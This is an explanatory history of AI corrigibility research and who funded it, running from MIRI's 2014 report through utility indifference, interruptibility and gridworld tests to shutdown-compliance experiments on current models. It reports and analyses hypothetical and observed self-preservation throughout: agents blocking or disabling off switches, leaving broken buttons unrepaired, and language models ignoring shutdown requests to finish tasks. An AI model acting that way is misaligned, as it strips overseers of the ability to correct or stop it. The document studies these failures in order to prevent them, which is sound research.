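# Who Researched and Funded AI Corrigibility, 2014 to 2026

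## What corrigibility is and how research on it gets paid for

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to cooperate when its developers or overseers try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. The word got this technical meaning in 2014, when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute used it for a property they expected advanced AI systems to lack by default. Since then a few dozen people, most of them in a handful of places, have worked on the subject, funded by donors, foundations, prize funds, universities, governments and AI companies.

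Much of the later work starts from the definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, so any system it builds must also be corrigible.

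Corrigibility requires more than obeying a stop command. Making a simple program halt at the press of a button is easy, as Soares and colleagues granted. They were concerned about systems capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to press the button, or building a second system without a button.

### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

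A household robot whose only job is to fetch coffee can have no fear of death or survival instinct and still work out that the coffee won't arrive if somebody switches it off on the way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues repeat in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

To make the argument exact, researchers describe the robot with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An idealised agent picks the action with the highest average number, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 10, not delivering it is worth 0, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody presses the switch on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it first tapes over the switch, losing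 half a point for the delay, its expected utility is 9.5, so it tapes over the switch.

The reasoning in the coffee example also applies to curing a disease or proving a theorem, because being switched off lowers the chance of reaching nearly any goal that the agent has not reached yet. Changing the agent's goal raises the same problem, because an agent that now pursues one goal will rate a future in which it pursues a different one as poor. Soares and colleagues noted that this holds even if the agent fully understands that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

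The obvious fix is to reward the robot for being switched off, but the reward has to be the right size. In this small example, the robot leaves its switch alone if the reward is between 5 and 10. If the reward is 20, the robot does best by pressing the switch itself immediately, because it can expect only 11 from carrying on as normal. If it cannot reach the switch, it has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses it. The range of rewards that work also depends on how much the robot loses by using the tape to interfere with the switch. The less it loses, the narrower the range, until only 10 remains, where the robot is indifferent. A designer would have to keep the reward balanced even in situations nobody had foreseen.

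The shutdown problem, the general form of this puzzle, is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and is otherwise useful. Soares and colleagues added that the agent should build new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Usefulness is a condition because an agent that never does anything would meet all the others. None of the utility functions they examined met every condition. They chose shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and therefore the easiest to specify. They did not expect engineers to fit literal buttons to real systems based on this work.

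The scope of the "almost any goal" claim is still disputed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the usual argument moves too quickly from one goal to a whole set of them. Staying switched on may help an agent fetch coffee but conflict with another of its goals, such as respecting people's wishes. Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on what else it values and how much, which the argument doesn't specify. He adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so the argument needs further premises to show that agents would resist shutdown in the cases that people worry about most.

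The 2015 paper contains a partial answer. In its example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, assuming they can always express dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The system learns which drugs make people feel most satisfied and resists being turned off before it can administer them. Its goal is, in a sense, to benefit people, but it is still incorrigible because that goal is a faulty version of what its programmers meant. The example shows that a concern for human welfare does not guarantee corrigibility, but not how often trained systems will turn out like this, so Thorstad's request for more premises stands. The coffee argument is sound for an idealised agent that has a fixed goal and understands its off switch, but experiments are needed to determine how closely present-day language models resemble that agent.

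### What counts as corrigibility research

Formal corrigibility theory defines corrigibility mathematically and proves which agents can satisfy the definition. It includes the 2015 paper and *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which proposes a way to change any goal so that an agent with that goal accepts updates to it. This work needs little equipment, so its main cost is qualified researchers' time.

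Some related research bears on corrigibility but isn't always presented under that name. It includes work on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption, and on which features of a task give an agent an incentive to interfere with its overseers. It also includes work on impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, and on power-seeking, the tendency to keep or gain options and resources because they help with almost any goal. Both topics are relevant because an agent that disables its off switch changes its surroundings and keeps its options open.

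Other research trains and tests real models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded sessions of AI agents at work and recorded how seven current models responded. The models could check a digital signature to verify that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with human developers. The highest failure rate for any combination of model and task set was 11.7%. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the task set, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, which is roughly the coffee robot's reasoning. However, a stated reason does not establish a motive, and on one task set the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious.

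One of the six *ShutdownMod* authors, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, has also proved theorems about the shutdown problem, so anyone doing even a simple headcount has to decide where to put him. Larger counts are even less precise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, puts the number of people on companies' post-training teams at more than 500 "in some sense". These teams shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, and part of their work is teaching models to accept instructions and corrections. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists only six research agendas that address how hard it is to make corrigibility last as systems grow more capable. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, counts only people who work directly on the concept, and calls their number "vanishingly tiny" in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*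 (2026).

Part of the disagreement is over what corrigibility means. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building models whose overriding objective is to empower their principals, the people whose corrections an AI system should accept, to guide, correct and control them. On that view, stopping when asked is only weak evidence that a model is corrigible. Harms (2026), in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, describes corrigibility as a broad disposition that includes pointing out one's own flaws unprompted, and finds it "easy and not very interesting" to show that current models sometimes fall short. Any figure for spending on corrigibility therefore needs a statement of what it includes, since Harms's standard would exclude much of the testing literature and a looser one would include a fair share of the industry's payroll.

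### Who pays, who chooses and for how long

When an institute receives an unrestricted gift, its leaders decide what their staff will study. MIRI, which was funded largely by donations, supported the original corrigibility paper out of its own funds. The money lasts as long as the institute has reserves and donors keep giving. The leaders can continue work that no outside funder has asked for, or drop it whenever they choose.

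A foundation's grant to a whole organisation works in a similar way, except that the foundation first makes sure it is satisfied with the organisation's general direction. These grants have recently become very large. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, was the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution works on alignment research in general, so not all of the $160 million can be counted as corrigibility funding.

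To get a project grant, researchers propose a question, and the funder accepts or declines it. The grants usually last one to three years. In MIRI's proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems*, from about 2015, Russell and MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire asked for $200,000 over two years. A postdoctoral researcher at three-quarters time would receive $135,000, while $30,000 would cover two half-months of Russell's time in the summer and $23,000 would cover a tenth of LaVictoire's time. The remaining $12,000 was for travel and a laptop. In practice, the grant would fund one junior researcher with some supervision. The applicants also expected partial support from Russell's related projects, which had money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Because funding can overlap in this way, adding up grants by title will misstate how much money went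 to corrigibility research.

Stipends are smaller and pay individuals directly, often people with no institution behind them. The applicant suggests the topic, a grantmaker decides whether to fund it, and the money typically runs out within months. The Long-Term Future Fund, which draws on many donors, has made many such grants. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists one of the shorter stipends, $20,000 for two people to spend eight weeks trying to formalise corrigibility. Some researchers have worked without any stipend. Koen Holtman, a systems architect who wrote several mathematical papers on corrigibility, describes his safety research as self-funded, so he chooses his own topics and can continue for as long as his savings last.

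Contest organisers set the question, and entrants work at their own expense in the hope of winning. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) offered up to $100,000 in a contest on corrigibility and one other alignment problem, but said most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. A winner gets one payment, which might cover a few months of further work but doesn't require any.

Retroactive prizes reward finished research. Researchers choose their topics long before a judge sees the results, so they, rather than the judge, bear the risk that a promising plan will fail. They also have to cover their own living expenses while they work. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 of these prizes in September, on top of $27,000 in July, and hoped that regular prizes would lead people to plan for them. For that to happen, researchers have to believe that there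 will be prize money next year.

Permanent university posts give researchers the most freedom for the longest time. A tenured professor can work on the shutdown problem for decades without asking permission. A postdoctoral researcher commonly has two or three years, and often has to choose work that fits a supervisor's grant or a centre's programme. A donor may fund a university post, in which case readers cannot tell from the university's name on a paper who paid for the work.

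Companies pay researchers a salary for as long as they hold the job. Managers set the broad agenda, but researchers often have room to choose projects within it. Companies also give them access to the most capable models and the computing power to train them, which most outsiders lack. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the incentives behind it. A company has commercial reasons to want a model that follows its users' corrections today, but much weaker reasons to pay for a theorem about idealised agents.

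Public grants usually begin with a government body's call for proposals. Officials define the area, researchers propose projects within it, and reviewers choose which to fund for a fixed term. The largest recent example, the Alignment Project, mixes public and private money. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute with two funded projects, describes it as a coalition of governments, research organisations and philanthropists led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project made 60 awards in its first round, from a total fund of £27 million. Like Resolution, it covers alignment as a whole.

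### Institutions and schemes, 2014 to 2026

| Years | Institution or scheme | Part in corrigibility research | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (closed 2024) | Named corrigibility and set out the shutdown problem | Donations and foundation grants |
| From 2016 | DeepMind | Adjacent work on interruption, incentives and side effects | Company salaries |
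| From 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | The off-switch game and related theory | Foundation grants, university posts |
| From 2017 | Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, including for work on impact and power-seeking | Many donors |
| From 2019 | Koen Holtman | Formal theory outside any institution | His own savings |
| 2022–2023 | AI Alignment Awards | Contest on the shutdown problem | Prize money |
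| 2022–2026 | AI companies and testing nonprofits | Training and testing of real models | Salaries and grants |
| 2023–2026 | University philosophers and theorists | Theorems and proposals on the shutdown problem | University posts and fellowships |
| From 2025 | Alignment Project | Grants for alignment research in general | Governments, companies and philanthropists |
| 2026 | Corrigibility Research Fund | Grants and retroactive prizes for corrigibility alone | Private philanthropy |
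| 2026 | Resolution | Alignment research in general | Coefficient Giving |

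## MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where the problem was named

Research on off switches began at Oxford about four years before the subject had a name. Stuart Armstrong worked there at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small group that studied large-scale risks to humanity. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. The guard offers little protection, because a clever enough AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, while leaving its goals otherwise unchanged. If such an AI did turn against people, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because disabling them would add a step to its plan and make the plan more likely to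 fail.

Armstrong's method ties the explosives to a random event, preferably a quantum measurement, so that the odds stay fixed. The designer then adjusts the utility of worlds where the explosives go off so that, on average, it equals the utility of worlds with the same history where they don't. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event no longer depend on how likely the explosion is. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the adjustment and still defeat its purpose, for instance by raising the value of betrayal in situations the adjustment doesn't cover.

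At MIRI, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein studied the proposal and found that it failed. Yudkowsky still called it a lot of conceptual progress, in an email reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI* (Soares, 2016), because earlier discussion had hardly got beyond joking that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the off switch.

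The word "corrigible" was suggested by Robert Miles, who is now known for his videos about AI safety. In a May 2014 comment on Yudkowsky's Facebook page, he proposed the term "corrigible reasoning", using a word that ordinarily means capable of being corrected or reformed. Yudkowsky later remembered coining the term himself, but credited Miles after seeing the old comment again. People at MIRI had already been discussing the concept.

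MIRI released the report *Corrigibility* that October. Its authors were Armstrong, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In *New paper*, MIRI described the last three as its "Friendly AI research team". Soares presented the work in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, during the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Researchers usually cite the workshop version, so the report is often dated 2015.

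### How utility indifference works

Suppose an agent gets 10 if it keeps running and 2 if somebody shuts it down, and loses 1 if it blocks the shutdown button. When the programmers are about to press the button, the agent blocks it, as the coffee robot did, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 2.

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down. Running on is worth 8 more than shutdown, so the designer adds 8 to the value of the shutdown outcome, bringing it to 10. Blocking the button still yields 9, so the agent does better by leaving it alone. It also has no reason to press the button itself, because shutdown is worth exactly as much as running on.

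A fixed payment of 8 would soon stop working. If a discovery raised the value of running on to 50, shutdown would still pay 10 and the agent would resist it again. If its prospects fell to 3, it would try to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's technique in which the compensation depends on what the agent does. For an action *a*, the payment is

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

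where *N* is the utility function for normal operation, *S* is the one for shutdown, and E stands for the average the agent expects. Adding *f*(*a*) to the shutdown utility makes the two cases equal on average, whatever *a* is. The agent does shut down when it sees the press, because by then the payment is the same whatever it does next and cannot affect its choice. Soares and colleagues also proved that it will not accept any cost, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

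That last result means the agent will not give up any utility to block the button, or to keep it working. Suppose the button is broken and repairing it lowers the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves the button broken, it keeps running and gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9 whether or not anybody presses it.

| What the agent does | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
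| Lets the programmers press a working button | 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Blocks a working button and runs on | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |
| Leaves a broken button broken and runs on | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs a broken button, which the programmers then press | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

Soares and colleagues illustrated the same failure with an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. The agent could write the software so that the machines also halt when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose the extra work lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the shutdown utility function gives −1,000 to an outcome in which the machines keep going. If the machines are built to halt, the agent gets 9 whether or not anyone presses the button. If they are not, it gets 10 when nobody presses the button, and when somebody does, it gets −1,000 plus a compensation of 1,010, which is also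 10. The agent therefore chooses machines that ignore the button, because the compensation grows to offset the penalty.

A stranger problem is that the agent picks its first action by looking only at the cases in which nobody presses the button, and it can influence which cases those are. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the only cases without a press are heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent behaves as though committing to shut down after tails prevented tails. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that people would press the button. Armstrong's quantum measurement would have avoided this because, unlike a person's decision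 to press a button, it is independent of everything that happens beforehand.

Soares and colleagues suspected that a different kind of hypothetical reasoning could fix the coin problem, and readers soon worked out a version in online discussion of the report. The agent asks what it would get if something outside the situation set the button to "not pressed", instead of looking at the cases in which nobody happens to press. Setting the button this way doesn't change the coin, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. Soares replied that MIRI had found something similar. Another participant then pointed out that a stranger could exploit such an agent. Suppose the programmers are certain to press, and the stranger offers to pay the agent 2 if the button's status is "not pressed", in return for 1 now. The agent comes out 1 ahead in the imagined case, so it accepts. The programmers then press,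 and the agent loses its 1. Soares agreed that the objection worked.

### What the 2014 report left open

The broken button problem looked harder to fix than the coin problem because two of the report's conditions conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser until the button is pressed cannot also spend effort keeping the button working. Somebody has to decide how much effort is appropriate, and "as much as it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

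Soares and colleagues also had not settled what shutting down means. A program on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its cranes at once. If it took the building apart first, it would have to stay partly active for days.

Soares and colleagues also argued against penalising the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button, a fix that most people think of early on. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. The researchers considered running such a search a design failure, even if it found nothing, and compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

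The 2014 report's best candidate failed the report's own list of conditions, and the report predicted that the eventual theory of corrigibility would look nothing like its own. The conditions have lasted better than the candidate. Koen Holtman's 2019 mathematical treatment took five of its six requirements from the report.

### Who paid for the work at MIRI

MIRI funded its share of the report mostly with money from individual donors. The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and made technical research its main activity only in 2013. It was still small in 2015, when it spent $1.65 million and took in about $1.6 million, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2016 one donor, Blake Borgeson, gave it $300,000.

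Corrigibility was only part of the research this money funded. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six research topics for the institute. Four concerned how to build an agent that reasons reliably, and a fifth, which included corrigibility, concerned agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes. They said they had found the most questions ready for study among the first four. But they also used error tolerance as their example of a problem that people cannot hand over to a smart AI, because an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to work on it.

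Outside funding arrived in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition for AI safety research. Elon Musk had committed $10 million to the programme, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records a further $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won a total of about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Fallenstein's project at MIRI received $250,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists improving "toy models of 'corrigible agents'" among the project's aims, along with work on agents embedded in their surroundings and cooperation between agents. The grant is an early case of an outside funder paying for corrigibility research under that name, though well under $250,000 went to that part of the project.

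Stuart Russell and Patrick LaVictoire presented corrigibility as a security problem in their two-year, $200,000 proposal. They tied it to the priorities of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, arguing that an AI system able to deceive its operators would be a formidable attacker. In the proposal, which MIRI put online, they promised a mathematical framework by the summer of 2016, an extended model of the shutdown problem by that autumn and small software demonstrations by the winter. Templates that would work for any AI system were a "stretch goal". They also planned to test whether an agent that tries to serve a person, without knowing exactly what that person wants, would accept correction. Soares and colleagues had doubted that such uncertainty would be enough, but the approach became a main line of work for Russell's group.

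### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Most of MIRI's donors had to take the quality of its mathematics on trust. Open Philanthropy, which was considering a much larger gift, tried to have experts check it. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers read the papers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the grantmakers and advisers then spent a day discussing it.

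Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It judged the combined output to be roughly what a bright graduate student might produce without a supervisor in one to three years. The paper on computer-checked self-reference, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. An outside reviewer of another paper was enthusiastic about the general area and called the MIRI researchers smart, but wrote that they had "no real computer science sensibilities".

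Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI had too little contact with universities and practical machine learning, and that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

None of the five results was about corrigibility. Four were about logical uncertainty (how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check). The fifth was about systems that reason about systems like themselves. The selection favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, and the 2014 report was too old for the eighteen-month window. So the reviews are poor evidence about the quality of MIRI's corrigibility work.

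The advisers' doubt about deep learning does carry over, however. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The 2014 shutdown models assume that programmers can write down an agent's utility function and add a correction term to it, which nobody knows how to do with a neural network. The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, so the advisers were worrying about the right scenario. But they may have undervalued a clear statement of the problem, the benefit Yudkowsky had claimed for such research in his email.

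Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than the larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It acknowledged that one could justify any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. It made the grant partly because its own assessment might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest of the four advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right values, and to increase the number of people working on AI risk. Part of the grant was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had put into the review.

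MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far and said in the same post that the reviews were "generally negative". It thought most of the criticisms were reasonable but defended two of the papers, saying that they had led directly to a stronger result, then unpublished, about reasoning under logical uncertainty.

Soares answered the reviewers point by point and published the forecasts he had made beforehand. For one paper, he had forecast a 60% chance of a lukewarm outside review, a 20% chance of a good one, and a 20% chance of a bad one. He disagreed with the reviewers mostly about strategy. He thought it would be very hard to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people build first. He also preferred questions that were a poor fit for university departments,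 because nobody else was likely to work on them.

Soares told Open Philanthropy that if MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. If MIRI had more than that, and more than it could spend on staff, it wanted to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, slightly less than the sum it had declined to give fourteen months earlier. The grant was for general support, not specifically for corrigibility. MIRI published much less of its research from late 2018, and did not return to corrigibility as a subject for funding until the 2026 fund.

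### How FHI ended

FHI also depended largely on gifts, but it was part of Oxford University, which had to approve how it raised and spent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university. FHI's share was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Researchers worked on temporary contracts, and in exchange they had no teaching duties and less and less pressure to publish in journals.

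Musk became a donor after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme recommended $1.5 million for a centre under Bostrom, but for AI strategy and policy, not for work like utility indifference. Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor, had given more than $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added nearly $250,000. These sums paid for work on subjects from pandemics to the ethics of digital minds, and corrigibility was a small part of it. Armstrong kept working on corrigibility and in 2016 published a paper on interruption with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind.

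The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In the institute's final report, as quoted by the Oxford Times, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Sandberg (2024) cautioned that this history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, was neither unbiased nor complete. The university called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers, but did not give a reason.

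Ough found blame on both sides. FHI's staff told him the freeze was meant to throttle them. They jokingly measured bureaucracy in "Oxfords", with one Oxford equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. The university found FHI careless and hard to deal with. Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email system, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These offences were small, and the more serious problem was probably that the faculty valued papers in respected philosophy journals and FHI did not much care about them, even as it grew larger than the faculty that housed it.

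FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, and FHI staff said the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Nobody in Ough's account describes a shortage of donors. A philanthropist once offered money to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept.

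Many of FHI's staff left before it closed, a good number of them with the Centre for the Governance of AI when it became a separate organisation. Armstrong had co-founded the company Aligned AI in 2022. Jan Leike, who was at FHI early in his career, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. AI companies now use it to teach models to follow instructions. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

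## DeepMind's work on interruption, incentives and side effects

Laurent Orseau, Armstrong's co-author on interruption, worked at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Over the next few years, several of his colleagues worked on related problems. Jan Leike was first author of a paper presenting a set of safety tests, Victoria Krakovna studied how to keep agents from doing needless damage, and Tom Everitt worked out how to infer an agent's incentives from a diagram. Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, co-wrote five of the papers. By 2018 the group also included Ramana Kumar, co-author of the one MIRI paper that had impressed Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer.

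DeepMind's salaried team could run experiments that a small institute of mathematicians could not easily attempt. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight staff members wrote a suite of test environments and trained two learning agents on them, 20 times each, for a million steps per run. The neural networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units, so a university department could have afforded the computing. Experience with such agents was probably harder to find. The agents needed a good deal of tuning before they learned even the simple part of each task, and both came from DeepMind, so people who knew them well were close by. Open Philanthropy had faulted MIRI for having too little contact with this kind of work.

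Some of the funding came from outside DeepMind. Armstrong held a fellowship named after the donor Alexander Tamas at the Future of Humanity Institute, and also listed MIRI as an affiliation. Ryan Carey, who worked on incentives with Everitt, was at Oxford. Eric Langlois was at the University of Toronto, funded by a Canadian research council.

### How to interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

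In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Interruptions can distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. The interruptions are meant to keep the robot dry, but they also lower the average reward for an outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

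Orseau and Armstrong first redefined interruption. When somebody presses the button, a fixed "interruption policy" temporarily takes over the agent's actions, for instance to stop it moving or back it away from a cliff. The learning algorithm processes these actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. Whether the interruption still distorts learning depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates.

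Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the entry towards a target made up of the reward just received, *r*, and the estimated value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ because it lies in the future:

Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

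Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available there, regardless of what the agent did. Sarsa uses the action the agent took, which was the forced one if somebody pressed the button.

In a small example from the paper, an agent in room 1 can stay there and earn 0.9 per step, or move to room 2 and earn 1 per step, starting with the move itself. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before it, so moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent in room 2 at least half the time, forcing it to take an action that earns no reward, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays in room 1, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns a value of 2, so the agent keeps entering room 2 and being interrupted.

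"Safe-Sarsa" fixes Sarsa by changing one line. Its update ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, the action it might have taken without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that both Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

The proof requires the button to fail sometimes while the agent is learning, because an agent that people always stop at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. In one version of the proof, the chance that a press works in a given situation is 1 − *c*/√*n* after *n* visits. With *c* = 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. This is fine for a theorem about the long run, but few engineers would accept an emergency stop that fails one time in ten.

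Orseau and Armstrong also designed a safely interruptible version of an ideal agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They offered the design as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist being switched off. MIRI called the paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility" in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

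An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong described a robot that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. At 1:59 it should put down whatever it is carrying, and they thought getting it to do so might need a completely different solution. Utility indifference has a similar gap, since an indifferent agent won't use any resources to repair its own shutdown button.

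Koen Holtman complained that Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper never discusses how to build the interruption mechanism. Its proofs begin after the signal has arrived and assume that the agent can't tamper with it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) explains why preventing tampering is the difficult part for advanced systems. The designers of a self-driving car can put the off switch where nothing the car controls could damage it, but an advanced agent with an internet connection could build or take over new machinery to reach the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes a related point, that the 2016 approach works only in models of the world that leave out the agent itself and its shutdown signals. Both objections seem right. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to keep a learner from picking up a bad habit, which is a smaller problem than restraining an agent that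 already understands what its switch does.

### Testing agents in gridworlds

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of them, none larger than ten squares by ten, to turn arguments about AI safety into tests that anyone could run. The agent usually earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The tests of off switches and side effects also have a second score, hidden from the agent, that records whether it behaved as its designers wanted. Leike and colleagues admitted that grading an agent on a score it can't see might look unfair, but they did it on purpose because real designers also leave things out of the reward.

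In the off-switch test, the agent has to pass through a narrow corridor where one square has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends, as if a warehouse worker had stopped it to avoid a collision. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, which makes its route a little longer. The few extra steps lower its score much less than a 50% chance of losing 50 points would, so an agent that only maximizes reward presses the button.

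Leike and colleagues tested two agents based on neural networks. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the results of its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not learn to press it, which is what the 2016 theory had predicted. But Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. When the agent chose to move left on the interruption square, the environment substituted a move up, which kept it in place. Rainbow had to record the move as "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that square gets it nowhere, and the interruption would have affected its estimates. Whether a safely interruptible algorithm stays that way in practice can therefore depend on which move it records.

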